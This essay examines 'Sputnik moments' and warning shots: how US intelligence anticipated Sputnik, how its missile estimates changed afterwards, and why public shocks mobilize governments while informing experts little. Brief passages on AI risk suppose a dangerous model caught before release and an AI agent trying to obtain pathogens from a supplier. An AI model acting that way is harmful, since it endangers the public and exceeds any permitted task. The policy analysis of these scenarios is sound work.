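# Sputnik Moments: Shocks That Mobilize Governments While Telling Experts Little

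## What a Sputnik moment is, and two ways an event can matter

A Sputnik moment is an event, usually a rival's technical success, that people take as a sign that their country is falling behind and must act. The phrase comes from the American reaction to Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched on 4 October 1957. Within a year the United States had its own satellites in orbit and a new civilian space agency, NASA. Politicians and commentators have since used the phrase about clean energy and economic competition. In artificial intelligence, the releases of the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model in 2025 drew comparable reactions.

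Experts often say they learned little from an event that alarmed everyone else. This may be true of some events but not others, or of only part of an event. For instance, American intelligence agencies expected a Soviet satellite but were much less sure about Soviet missiles.

### The satellite

Sputnik was a metal sphere 58 cm across. It weighed 83.6 kg and circled the Earth about every 98 minutes, according to NASA's *The Dawn of the Space Age*. The Soviet Union launched it as a contribution to the International Geophysical Year, a multinational programme of Earth research that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958. The programme's organisers had called in 1954 for satellites to be launched, and the American and Soviet governments had both announced that they would launch one.

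The rocket was the R-7, which Soviet engineers had developed as an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), able to carry a nuclear warhead between continents. Sergei Korolev, the chief designer, had planned a more complex scientific satellite, but when it fell behind schedule he quickly built a simple one. According to NASA's *65 Years Ago*, it carried no scientific instruments, only a transmitter that beeped. The batteries lasted three weeks. Korolev insisted that even "the most dilapidated receiver" should pick up the signal, according to The Space Review's *Sputnik remembered*.

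Americans could worry about the satellite itself or about the rocket that launched it. The satellite could only beep, although it was some fifty times heavier than the 3.5-pound one the United States was preparing. The rocket was an ICBM, and Scientific American describes the military as awed by its apparent power. Many people feared that a country able to launch satellites could also launch nuclear weapons at American cities.

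### A description and a call to action

People use "Sputnik moment" in two ways that are easy to confuse. Sometimes they mean that a rival has shown a lead. That is a factual claim, and anyone can ask whether the lead exists, what it is in and how large it is. At other times they are calling for action, and mostly want money, effort or attention for something.

Later American politicians have tended to use "Sputnik moment" more as a call to action than as a description of a particular event. Live Science's *What Exactly Is a 'Sputnik Moment'?* reports that President Barack Obama and Senator John Kerry used the phrase for the country's need to catch up with others, especially in clean energy and technology. Steven Chu, then the energy secretary, pointed to Chinese progress in wind power, nuclear reactors and high-speed rail, which is a trend across several industries rather than a single event.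 The Globalist's *A Look Back at the Original "Sputnik Moment"* (2011) notes that by January 2011 Obama was applying the phrase to the country's economic challenges in general.

A speaker in a 2007 National Park Service text went further, wondering whether some future shock would "galvanize us" and whether the country had already missed such chances with Hurricane Katrina and a bridge collapse. Neither disaster involved a rival, so in this usage a Sputnik moment is any shock large enough to make people act.

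A person can reject the description and still answer the call, as President Dwight Eisenhower did. He played the satellite down as "one small ball in the air", but in July 1958 he signed the law that created NASA. An essay from CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues that he had reason to be calm about the technology, because the Soviets were not as far ahead as the public and the media believed. It also argues that he was wrong to think being first would carry little prestige. The Soviet leadership apparently made a similar mistake. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, did not put Sputnik at the top of its front page the day after the launch, and changed its coverage only after the uproar in the United States.

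### Warning shots: evidence or mobilization

A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that could lead people to act against a larger danger. That danger may be an epidemic, an unsafe reactor or a technology that its own makers cannot control, so a warning shot need not involve a rival. Much of the recent writing about warning shots concerns AI.

Writers use the term "warning shot" loosely. The EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective charity and global risk, has a wiki entry, *Warning shot*, that defines the term more strictly, as a global catastrophe that makes even worse ones less likely by raising concern. The entry uses "warning sign" for anything that raises concern, even a persuasive book, but acknowledges that many writers treat the two terms as synonyms.

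People use the term loosely for an event that matters because it is strong evidence or because it gets people to act. An event's evidential value is how much it should change an observer's beliefs, given what that observer already knew. Its mobilizing effect is how much it changes what people and institutions do, regardless of its effect on their beliefs.

Guest (2023), in *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)*, gives a nearly pure version of the second view. A Risk Awareness Moment is the point at which the people who matter for a decision have become worried enough about catastrophic AI risks that drastic countermeasures are feasible, though not guaranteed. Guest deliberately leaves the cause open. It could be an AI system's failure or a popular book, and opinion could shift suddenly or gradually. Who needs to be worried also depends on the measure. For an agreement between laboratories, it may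 be only their leaders, while for a national law it includes people in government and perhaps voters too.

An event can prompt a strong response while providing little new information, and the reverse also happens. Suppose a woman lives on a street of a hundred homes. She knows from police figures that burglars enter about one home in fifty each year, so she should expect about two break-ins on the street annually. When somebody breaks in next door, she learns very little about her own risk, but she buys a better lock the next morning. Some months later, the lock's maker writes to tell her that a fault lets anyone open that model with a screwdriver. This should raise her estimate of her risk a good deal, but she puts the letter in a drawer and forgets about it.

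Two cyberattacks illustrate the difference between mobilizing governments and informing experts. In 2015 hackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States, but never reached the pipeline's controls. The company shut the line down anyway, which led to petrol queues, panic buying and direct involvement by the White House. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026), an essay arguing against waiting for such events, judges the attacks on the Ukrainian grid more sophisticated, yet finds that they made little lasting impression outside the security community. The Ukrainian attacks were better evidence of whether hackers could switch off physical equipment. Geography explains part of the difference in reaction, since the Ukrainian blackout did not affect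 Americans directly.

In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht expects the same split in AI policy. A test that catches a dangerous model before release, or a supplier who grows suspicious just before shipping pathogens to an AI agent, would be worrying evidence, but Leicht doubts that many such near-misses would make national headlines. Leicht's example of the reverse is the broader release of DeepSeek's R1, which Leicht describes as a fairly marginal technical event that set off a self-reinforcing media reaction, though how marginal it was is disputed.

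Engineers cannot simply design a signal so that it mobilizes people. Fire alarms are meant to do this, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that they work mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave the building. Grace (2021) replies that people quite often sit through them. In her view, groups usually accept a danger more gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early. If she is right, a history that covers only single dramatic events will leave out much of how societies respond to risk.

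### Priors and likelihood ratios

An event's evidential value for a claim depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the event is if the claim is true than if it is false. To update, an observer converts the prior, the probability they gave the claim before the event, into odds and multiplies by this ratio.

Consider the claim that the Soviet Union has a rocket powerful enough to reach the United States. Suppose, using invented figures, that a Soviet satellite launch in the autumn of 1957 has a 50% chance if the claim is true and a 5% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5 divided by 0.05, or 10.

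A newspaper reader who thought the claim 20 per cent likely starts from odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 10 gives 10 to 4, or about 71 per cent. An intelligence analyst who already thought it 95 per cent likely starts from 19 to 1 and ends at 190 to 1, or about 99.5 per cent. The same evidence moves the reader by 51 percentage points and the analyst by fewer than five, so any statement about how much Sputnik revealed needs to specify the observer.

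The speaker also has to say which claim the event is evidence about. A satellite in orbit is good evidence that the Soviet Union has a powerful rocket, but poor evidence that it has hundreds of them ready with warheads. A country with only a handful could have launched the satellite too, so the likelihood ratio for the second claim is not far above 1. Americans who inferred the second claim from the first were on their way to believing in the missile gap, the mistaken idea that the Soviet Union had, or soon would have, many more ICBMs than the United States.

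Members of the public must have differed widely in how likely they thought a Soviet satellite was. The Soviet press had carried several hundred articles on space travel since 1953. On 2 June 1957, the *New York Times* reported on its front page that the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had said the rockets and instruments for a satellite were ready. According to *The Space Review*, this publicity made a difference in the West, whereas CSIS describes a public with little forewarning. Both may be right, because a front-page story raises expectations only among people who read and believe it, and Americans in 1957 had some reason to discount Soviet boasts.

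An event can also be terrible and still give a particular observer only modest evidence. The post *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study in which sceptics about AI risk expected to raise their estimate of the risk from 0.10 to 0.25 per cent after a series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. That implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, a quarter of the one in the invented satellite example. The sceptics were forecasting their own future opinions, which people may be bad at. The figures also cover only belief, not what the same sceptics, or their governments, would do after 100,000 deaths.

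*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* counts a warning shot as successful only if it leads to effective action, and one of its conditions is that the audience did not fully predict the event. It rightly defines "unexpected" relative to the observer. Sputnik meets this condition only if the audience is the public. Hudson Institute's *The Sputnik Moment* contrasts a shocked country with a White House whose statements were subdued because it had access to secret intelligence. Yet the officials with the least to learn were the ones who then had to approve programmes and sign laws. Surprise in one group can evidently lead another to act, so a search for changed beliefs among the people who acted may find none even when the event caused their action.

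A strong reaction also doesn't have to favour caution. The United States responded to Sputnik by speeding up its own development, and the same essay warns that an impressive military use of AI could bring more investment. The essay lists "backlash", meaning hostility to further AI development, as a separate condition.

For any event that someone calls a Sputnik moment or a warning shot, then, there are three things to find out:

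- Who learned what from it? The answer needs a named group, a specific claim and some record of what that group believed beforehand.
- What did it set in motion? Budgets, laws and new agencies count here, including those that people had proposed earlier and would perhaps have obtained anyway.
- In which direction did it push? People may try to get ahead of a rival, or to slow the technology and make it safer, and sometimes they do neither.

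## What US intelligence knew before the launch, and what it changed afterwards

American officials had been recording their expectations about a Soviet satellite for three years when Sputnik was launched. Many of those records are now public, so readers can compare what the intelligence agencies believed before the launch with what they believed ten weeks after it. The agencies' view of Soviet missiles changed a good deal, but only partly because of the satellite.

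The fullest account of the warnings, *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley 2017), draws on the CIA's records and concludes that the agency had warned the president accurately. Ryan was a CIA analyst, Keeley belonged to the agency's history staff, and they published in its own journal. The intelligence historian Vince Houghton is somewhat sceptical, remarking in Code and Dagger's *CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents* that agencies sometimes produce such papers to protect themselves. The estimates were written before the launch, so hindsight could not have shaped their wording, but the choice of which ones to highlight and the verdict of success call for more caution.

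### The warnings, 1954 to early 1957

In September 1954 Richard Bissell, a special assistant to the CIA's director, wrote that launching a small satellite within three years was "almost certainly feasible". He thought the Soviet Union and the United States were about equally able to do it, and suggested that the United States go first for the prestige. Sputnik was launched three years and ten days after his memo. According to the Wilson Center's *New Sources on Sputnik*, a long and ambitious satellite proposal from Soviet engineers had reached Dmitrii Ustinov, the minister of the defence industry, in May 1954. Ryan and Keeley give no sign that Bissell knew of it.

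By May 1955 the National Security Council (NSC), where the president met his senior advisers on defence and foreign policy, had a draft satellite policy known as NSC 5520, now filed with the council's *Implications of the Soviet Earth Satellite for U. S. Security* (1957). The drafters expected "considerable prestige and psychological benefits" for whichever nation launched first. They thought everyone would see the connection to ICBM technology, and that a Soviet first might weaken the will of non-communist countries to resist Soviet threats. They also said a satellite would make a poor weapon, because a bomb released from one would stay in orbit beside it. Nelson Rockefeller, then a special assistant to Eisenhower, called the matter "a race that we cannot afford to lose".

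In December 1955, the US intelligence agencies estimated when the Soviet Union could launch a satellite. Their National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) 11-12-55, a written judgement agreed among the agencies, said the Soviet Union could have a "relatively uninstrumented vehicle by 1958". A month later, the CIA's Office of Scientific Intelligence moved the date up to late 1956 or early 1957, provided that Soviet leaders cared greatly about being first and spared no expense or effort. In October 1956, its analysts still thought early 1957 was possible. NIE 11-5-57 of March 1957, released as CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field* (1957), gave 1957 as the date and judged that the Soviet Union would probably make a major effort to be first.

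These dates changed more than the later claims of success suggest. The Soviet Union launched no satellite in early 1957, but nobody had to admit an error, because the analysts had written only about what it could do. Such estimates are hard to prove wrong, and the agencies could have defended their record almost as easily if the launch had slipped into 1958.

### Knowing the year but not the day

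By 1955 at the latest, the CIA had what intelligence officers call strategic warning: it knew that a Soviet satellite launch was likely within a given period. Clues accumulated through 1957, but the agency never properly had tactical warning, which is knowing the day of the launch.

In April 1957 analysts received new information that the Soviets were preparing to launch something, but they could not tell whether it was a satellite or an ICBM. On 10 May Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, made a late addition to a briefing for Eisenhower. Photographs from the U-2 spy plane showed missile activity at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, where Sputnik would later be launched. The discovery undid CIA analysts' guess that the satellite would go up from Kapustin Yar, the known test range far from Tyuratam. They had based that guess on a Soviet delegate's statement at a 1956 conference that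 American radar would spot the satellite within minutes of launch.

The summer's reports were inconsistent about when the launch would come. A Soviet scientist told the Soviet press that it would be "in the next few months", but the CIA treated the remark cautiously in its weekly summary of 27 June. On 5 July Dulles wrote to Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, that information on timing was "very sketchy" and that his analysts did not think the evidence good enough for "a probability statement". Less than two weeks later the CIA had a report that a Soviet scientist had told another scientist, correctly, that the launch would be in September or October.

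The last formal estimate before Sputnik dealt with missiles. On 26 August the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful ICBM flight. When a congressional subcommittee asked the CIA about it three days later, the agency could neither confirm nor deny the claim. By 18 September the intelligence agencies had concluded that the Soviet Union had probably tested two ICBMs, on 21 August and 7 September. They reported this in a Special NIE (SNIE), the kind of estimate that answers one urgent question: SNIE 11-8-57, released as CIA's *Evaluation of Evidence Concerning Soviet ICBM Flight Tests* (1957). They had identified a new test range about 3,500 nautical miles (6,500 km) long, from Tyuratam to Klyuchi on the Kamchatka peninsula. But on the missiles' range, accuracy and type they had only Soviet statements and what they could infer from the length of the test range.

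At the end of September, a Soviet scientist attending a conference in Washington said he could not discuss details of the satellite because it was "still undergoing tests". The CIA's report of his remark, dated 30 September, left the impression that no launch was near. The conference closed on 4 October, the day of the launch. A few hours before the launch, Herbert Scoville, the agency's senior scientific intelligence officer, said an announcement could come at any time.

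Eloise Page, who worked in the CIA unit that collected scientific intelligence, remembered it differently. She said in an interview years later that by May 1957 "we had everything there was to know about the Sputnik", including a launch window of 20 September to 4 October. She recalled urging Colonel Jack White, who headed the missile division in the Office of Scientific Intelligence, to circulate a warning in July, but said he refused because the information came from the Soviets. Ryan and Keeley found no report from before July that predicted a September or October launch. If Page was right at least about July, the agency's collectors had something close to tactical warning and its analysts discounted it, which would make the episode less of a success than the official account suggests.

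The CIA's public statements have also become more definite than its files. On its web page for the Sputnik documents, the agency says its scientific office reported in June 1957 that a launch was imminent. That is hard to reconcile with what Dulles wrote to Quarles in the first week of July.

The CIA was more candid in a classified review from May 1958. It recalled that "we said that the Soviets could orbit an earth satellite in 1957" and that the agency was very proud when they did. "Yet we had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite," it added. A separate post-mortem found that the March 1957 estimate was based more on educated guesses than on hard facts. Scoville told trainees in 1961 that "we guessed right, but still did not succeed", because the warning lacked the facts that might have persuaded anyone to act.

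The warning also reached few people outside the executive branch, so Sputnik surprised most of Congress about as much as it surprised newspaper readers. The CIA checked its records of the eight missile briefings it had given to two committees in 1956 and 1957 and found no mention of the satellite estimate. This contradicted Senator Richard Russell, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, who said in October 1957 that the agency had kept senior members of Congress fully informed. William Minshall, an Ohio congressman who accused the CIA of being "asleep at the switch", had almost certainly never heard the estimate.

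### The decision not to race

Eisenhower heard the warnings but did not rush the satellite programme. NSC 5520 had allowed the programme on condition that it did not materially delay other major defence programmes. Eisenhower also wanted to keep military rocket technology secret from the Soviets, and he hoped to establish "freedom of space", the principle that a satellite may pass over any country without its consent. If nobody objected to a scientific satellite, it would be harder to object to a spy satellite later.

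In the autumn of 1955 the administration had to choose between the Army's existing Redstone rocket and the Naval Research Laboratory's Vanguard, an unclassified project that offered better instruments but needed two rocket stages that were still in development. Officials picked Vanguard, although it would not be ready before 1958, a year later than the Army's rocket. According to the National Archives' *Eisenhower Sputnik Conference Memo*, Wernher von Braun, who led the Army's rocket engineers, had warned in 1954 that American prestige would suffer if another country launched first. His team later flew a Jupiter-C rocket 3,300 miles without a satellite on board. According to Time's *Reach for the Stars*, his commander ordered him to check in person that the fourth stage was not live, presumably so that it could not reach orbit by accident.

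CIA officials kept pressing, and in April 1956 Scoville warned Dulles of "serious damage" to American scientific prestige if the Soviets went first. When the council reviewed the rising cost of Vanguard that May, Eisenhower said he had never been notably enthusiastic about the programme but could not back out after announcing it. Ryan and Keeley doubt that better intelligence would have changed his mind, and the choice of Vanguard supports their view. The administration knew that the slower rocket might let the Soviets win, and accepted the risk because it put other aims first.

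Before the United States had a satellite of its own, Eisenhower told congressional leaders that the "psychological factor of beating the Russians" had come up only very recently, according to the State Department's *Record of Legislative Leadership Meeting*, but it was already in the policy paper he had approved in 1955.

The discussions just after the launch show how little the satellite changed Eisenhower's thinking. The Eisenhower Library lists two conferences with the president on 8 October. According to Code and Dagger's summary of the memo from the first conference, Eisenhower asked why the United States had not beaten the Soviets. He seemed satisfied when officials told him that the military could have launched a satellite months earlier, but that they had kept the civilian and military rocket programmes separate for appearances and secrecy.

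When the full council met two days later, Dulles told the members that the launch "had not come as a surprise", according to the minutes (National Security Council, 1957). The minutes also record him saying that the agencies had expected the Soviets to be able to launch at any time after November 1957, which would have made Sputnik a month early. The estimates had given an earlier date, so either Dulles or the note-taker probably made a mistake.

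Quarles then said the Soviets had done the United States a favour on freedom of space, because Sputnik had passed over practically every country on Earth and nobody had protested. In the clearest admission of the meeting, he said Soviet long-range rocketry was "even more advanced" than American officials had believed, although they had always thought the Soviets could launch a satellite. In the terms of the previous section, this was a small update about the satellite and a larger one about the rocket.

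Some of those present wanted a bigger response. Arthur Larson, the director of the US Information Agency, asked whether the country should plan to win the next breakthroughs, such as a manned satellite or a flight to the moon. Christian Herter, the acting secretary of state, described the first foreign reactions as "pretty somber" and said that even the best allies needed reassurance. But Detlev Bronk, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, warned against drawing the whole scientific community into a race. Eisenhower sided with Bronk and said officials should tell Congress and the press that the government had "a good plan" and would stick to it.

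### The revised missile estimate

After the launch, the agencies estimated that the first Soviet ICBMs would arrive about two years earlier than they had previously expected. In March 1957 they had written that they had "no direct evidence" of Soviet ICBM development, though they believed it was a high priority, and they had expected the first missiles in 1960 or 1961. In December, SNIE 11-10-57, released as CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), moved the date to between mid-1958 and mid-1959. Both estimates were for the same milestone, a first unit equipped with prototype missiles.

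CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957), a briefing note of 11 December, attributes the change in the estimate to impressive Soviet testing, considered alongside long Soviet experience with missiles and the apparent priority of the programme. It also shows that the agencies had revised the estimate before. In October 1954 they expected an ICBM to be ready for mass production in about 1963, or 1960 at the earliest, and by December 1955 they had moved the date to 1960 or 1961.

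The satellites were only part of the reason for the revision. By December the agencies had counted four launches from Tyuratam, two in August and September and the two that carried satellites on 4 October and 3 November. They had also observed 22 launches of shorter-range missiles from Kapustin Yar in a single month. Nobody reran the estimate without the satellites, so it is impossible to say how far the missile tests alone would have moved the date.

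The satellites did provide good evidence about thrust. The analysts calculated that the Soviets needed at least a two-stage rocket to put Sputnik 1, with its announced weight of 185 pounds, into orbit. The first stage would need about 100 tons of thrust and the second about 35. As a missile, the same rocket could carry a 2,000-pound warhead some 3,800 to 4,500 nautical miles. The second satellite, which reportedly weighed 1,120 pounds, would have needed either a third stage or a much stronger first stage, perhaps with paired engines. A missile with the stronger first stage could fly 5,000 to 6,000 nautical miles. The analysts could not tell which design the Soviets had used, and their calculations relied on weights the Soviets had announced.

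Orbiting a satellite also showed that the Soviets could separate rocket stages in flight. It showed much less about whether they could hit a city or an airfield. The agencies assumed that an ICBM would need a "circular error probable" of 5 nautical miles or less, meaning that at least half the warheads would land within about 9 km of the target. A guidance error that hardly matters in a satellite launch could send a warhead well outside that circle. The agencies thought the Soviets could solve the guidance problem, but their evidence came from the 700-mile missile, whose guidance they believed was already better than a satellite launch required. A warhead must also survive reentry into the atmosphere, which Sputnik did not have to do. The agencies had no intelligence about the Soviet design for reentry, but concluded from American experience that it was unlikely to cause delay.

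The satellites weakened the missile evidence in one respect. In September the agencies had taken the two earlier flights from Tyuratam as probable ICBM tests. After satellites were launched from the same site, those flights could equally have been rehearsals for Sputnik, since the Soviets would presumably have tested the rocket before using it to launch a satellite. The majority decided this made little practical difference, because early flights of either kind would test the engines, stage separation and rough guidance. They dated the start of the ICBM flight test programme to 21 August.

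The intelligence chief of the Joint Staff, which serves the heads of the armed services, disagreed. He believed that the first two flights were mainly satellite tests and that the ICBM flight programme described in the estimate had not yet begun. He thought the Soviets might have up to ten missiles of doubtful reliability in the second half of 1958 but would not reach the estimate's standard until about mid-1959. That date is the end of the majority's range, so he differed from them by a year at most.

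The Army's intelligence chief disagreed with the majority about which type of missile the Soviets would build first. The majority expected them to go straight to a 5,500-mile weapon with a large new first stage. He pointed to the lack of evidence for paired engines or a single engine of equivalent power. He also argued that if the agencies accepted the Soviet figures for the satellites' weight, they should accept the Soviet statements that the second satellite had used three stages. He therefore expected a smaller missile first, with a range of 3,800 to 4,500 nautical miles, which the Soviets would improve later. Such a missile could not reach every important American target from most of the Soviet Union. To hit the most distant ones, crews would have to fire from the Chukotsk Peninsula, opposite Alaska. But he also thought this approach could be the quickest route to an ICBM.

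### From ten missiles to five hundred

In the December estimate, the agencies also judged that the Soviet Union could probably have 100 ICBMs about a year after its first ten, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten. Given the estimate's earliest and latest dates, the Soviet Union could reach 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1962. These projections contributed to the belief in a missile gap.

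The analysts acknowledged that these figures had a thin basis. They had "arbitrarily" chosen 500 missiles and 50 launch sites to see whether the Soviet economy could bear a programme of that size. They did not know which factories were working on ICBMs, and they had no direct evidence of ICBM launch sites. They calculated that output would have to reach about 40 missiles a month, and that the sites and missiles would cost between $2.2 billion and $3.5 billion without the warheads, depending mainly on whether the launchers were on trains, above ground or in hardened shelters. They concluded that all of this was well within Soviet means. As with the satellite, they were estimating what the Soviet Union could do, but readers could more easily take this figure as a forecast because it came with dates and followed a Soviet success.

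An example with invented numbers shows how little anyone could learn from the satellite about 500 missiles. Suppose that in the summer of 1957 an insider thought a Soviet launch by the end of the year was 90% likely, and an outsider thought it was 10% likely. Information theorists measure surprise in bits. An event to which someone gave probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits for that person, so calling a coin toss wrongly carries one bit.

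- For the insider, the launch carries log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits.
- For the outsider, it carries log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.3 bits, roughly the surprise of a coin landing heads three times in a row and a little more.

The outsider is about 22 times as surprised. Now suppose both had given a 30% chance to a different claim, that the Soviet Union would have several hundred ICBMs within three years. A country planning such a force would perhaps be slightly more likely to have a rocket ready for a satellite in 1957. So let the insider put the chance of a launch at 93% if the large force is coming, against 90% overall, and let the outsider put it at 12%, against 10% overall. Each multiplies the 30% by the first figure and divides by the second:

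- insider: 0.30 × 0.93 / 0.90 = 0.31
- outsider: 0.30 × 0.12 / 0.10 = 0.36

The insider's estimate therefore changes by one percentage point and the outsider's by six. Most of the outsider's surprise is about whether the Soviets could build a big rocket at all, and it has very little effect on the outsider's estimate of how many they will build.

An insider who already gave the launch a 90% chance can raise their belief in any other claim by at most a ninth of its earlier value after seeing the launch, because the launch cannot be more than 100% likely if that claim is true. In this example, the belief could rise from 30% to just over 33%. The real analysts' beliefs may have had room to change more, because in July 1957 they had declined to give a probability at all.

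US intelligence agencies took the satellite calmly and revised their view of Soviet rocketry, which the evidence supported. Their projected increase from ten Soviet missiles to 500 rested on assumptions about Soviet priorities and industry. Another satellite would have done little to test those assumptions; the agencies needed to find the launch sites. A panel of outside experts told the CIA that American experience with ballistic missiles lagged two to three years behind the Soviet Union's and urged it to expand its technical staff without delay. The CIA set up a Guided Missiles Task Force in response.

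## Why a public event can move people who learn little from it

Within a week of Sputnik's launch, Washington was in uproar over a satellite that American intelligence agencies had expected and a rocket whose test flights they had probably already detected. Social scientists have several explanations for such reactions, which differ on who reacts, how quickly, and whether an event needs to change anyone's mind.

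### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that outsiders do learn something. Newspaper readers and most members of Congress had thought a Soviet launch less likely than the analysts did. If this were the whole explanation, the people who knew least beforehand should react most, and publishing the intelligence estimates earlier should have made the reaction to the launch much weaker.

A vivid event can also make people take facts they already know more seriously. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued in the 1970s that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of examples, a habit they called the availability heuristic. Someone who has always known that houses burn down may buy a smoke alarm only after seeing it happen.

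In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how public alarm can reinforce itself. Some people take their neighbours' worry as evidence of danger, while others voice worry to avoid looking foolish or callous. As more people talk about the danger, it becomes easier to call to mind, so still more people talk about it. Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for activists, journalists and politicians who deliberately speed up this process. On their account, alarm should build over days as coverage does, and people may sound more worried in public than they are in private.

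People also learn about each other from a public event. It can make a fact common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe used this idea to explain ceremonies and television advertising. People want a new kind of computer more if others will have one too, so a company launching one gains from advertising during a programme that everyone knows everyone is watching. If common knowledge matters, the same facts should have more effect when people hear them together than separately, even on people who already believed them.

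The last explanation is about attention. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), observed that Congress and the president can deal with only a few problems at a time. Specialists handle the rest, and policy hardly changes for years, then changes abruptly when attention shifts. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examined what he called focusing events: sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or suggest greater harm to come, and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. Such events help groups that already have a complaint or a proposal. The people who spoke loudest in 1957 should therefore be those who had been complaining before the launch.

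### Ten legislators

The common-knowledge explanation is the least intuitive because, under it, an event can change what people do without changing what they think of the danger. For example, ten legislators might all be privately convinced that their country needs a large new missile programme. Backing it in a small minority could end a career, so each would back it only if at least six of the other nine did.

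If all ten act, each sees nine colleagues acting and has no reason to stop. If none act, each sees nobody acting and has no reason to start. Both outcomes are stable, and they are the only stable ones:

- With seven, eight or nine acting, those still outside see at least seven colleagues acting, so they join.
- With five or fewer acting, each of them sees at most four others, so they drop out.
- With exactly six acting, each of the six sees only five others and withdraws. The four holdouts see six and step forward, but four are too few to last.

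Now suppose a CIA officer briefs each legislator separately and in detail on the danger. All ten become surer of something they already believed, but nothing happens, because they were waiting for each other rather than for evidence about missiles. Even a legislator who knows that the other nine had the same briefing may doubt that they know about each other's briefings, or that they would take the risk.

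A modest change in how likely a legislator thinks colleagues are to act can greatly change the expected chance of finding enough allies. A legislator who gives each of nine colleagues a 50 per cent chance of acting, independently of the rest, can expect about a 25 per cent chance of finding at least six allies. If the estimate for each colleague rises to 70 per cent, that chance rises to about 73 per cent.

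A public event can bring about that change, but only under fairly demanding assumptions. All ten legislators must see the event and know that the others have seen it. They must also all read it as a sign that it is time to act and that the missile programme is the right response. Finally, each must come to expect that at least six others will act. A satellite doesn't guarantee this. If all ten see it and each still expects the others to do nothing, they will all do nothing, and their expectations will have been correct. They could also solve their problem without a satellite, by using a letter that takes effect only when seven people have signed it.

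Even an official with good secret information may be swayed by a public event. *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, shows why. In its model, each person wants to be right about the facts and also to stay close to what everyone else does. Everyone sees a public signal with precision α, and each person has a private signal with precision β. (Precision is one divided by the variance of the signal's error, so higher precision means a more accurate signal.) Someone who cared only about the facts would give the public signal a weight of α/(α + β). If r, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much people care about matching each other, the weight rises to α/(α + β(1 − r)).

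Suppose the private signal is four times as precise as the public one. If only accuracy mattered, the public signal's weight would be 1/5, or 20 per cent. With r at 0.75, its weight rises to 1/(1 + 4 × 0.25), or 50 per cent. An official can know that a headline is a poor guide to Soviet rockets and still follow it because it is a good guide to what everybody else will do.

### The missile announcement in August

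Less than six weeks before Sputnik, the Soviet Union had given Americans a more direct reason to worry by announcing that it had tested a weapon. On 26 August, TASS's *Announcement of Soviet ICBM Test* (1957) described an intercontinental rocket that had covered "a huge distance in a short time" and landed in "a specified region". It added that the Soviet Union could now send rockets to any part of the globe without relying on bombers that air defences could shoot down.

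The announcement made the front page of the *New York Times*, but the government treated it mainly as a diplomatic matter. According to the *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), Eisenhower and his advisers discussed it on 28 August, after the Middle East and together with a Soviet speech on disarmament. The White House replied to both at noon with its own disarmament statement. In September, Time (1957) mentioned the missile in a story about Soviet diplomacy, alongside arms shipments to Syria. TASS had encouraged this reading by devoting much of its announcement to nuclear tests and disarmament. Talks on those subjects were about to resume in London, as the New Zealand newspaper Press noted in *Russia Claims New Weapon* (1957).

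Senator Henry Jackson of Washington responded to the missile news by renewing his complaint that the administration had delayed American missiles. The N.Z. Press Association's *Intermediate Range U.S. Missile Ready* reported this on 29 August, but led with the better news that the Army's Jupiter missile had just flown its planned 1,500 miles without problems. In October, according to Time's *DEFENSE*, Jackson was proclaiming "a week of shame and danger". He now had an audience, though his opinion of the missile programme had apparently not changed.

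Part of the difference between August and October was ordinary learning. The August announcement of a missile test was more directly relevant to the threat, but the October satellite launch was much harder to fake. A government can announce a test that went badly or never took place, and even American intelligence took about three weeks to conclude that this one had probably happened. The newspaper reader in the earlier example thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the Soviet Union had a rocket able to reach the United States. Suppose the Soviets were only twice as likely to announce a successful test if they had the rocket as if they did not. The announcement would move the reader to 33 per cent, and the satellite, with its likelihood ratio of 10, would then move the reader to 83 per cent.

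The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made the same point to the *New York Times*. He said that some American statesmen had not believed the missile announcement, but that only "technically ignorant people" could doubt it now, according to *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a chapter of *Eisenhower for Our Time*. On 17 October 1957, the United States Information Agency concluded in *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* that the launch had made Soviet propaganda in general more credible. In a 1959 review, since published by NASA, the agency found "a revolutionary revision" in world estimates of Soviet power. The agency had an interest in such findings because its job was to improve America's standing abroad, but they fit what Khrushchev was saying.

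Both events were front-page news, so publicity alone cannot explain the difference. In October it was common knowledge that the Soviets had done something, rather than only claimed something, as in August. Many people also treated a working ICBM as equally certain. Time warned that this was far from established. It quoted the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, who said that 560 miles up was only the distance from Bonn to Vienna and did not prove that a Soviet missile could cross an ocean. Adenauer was underrating the rocket, but he was right that reaching orbit and hitting a distant target are different tasks.

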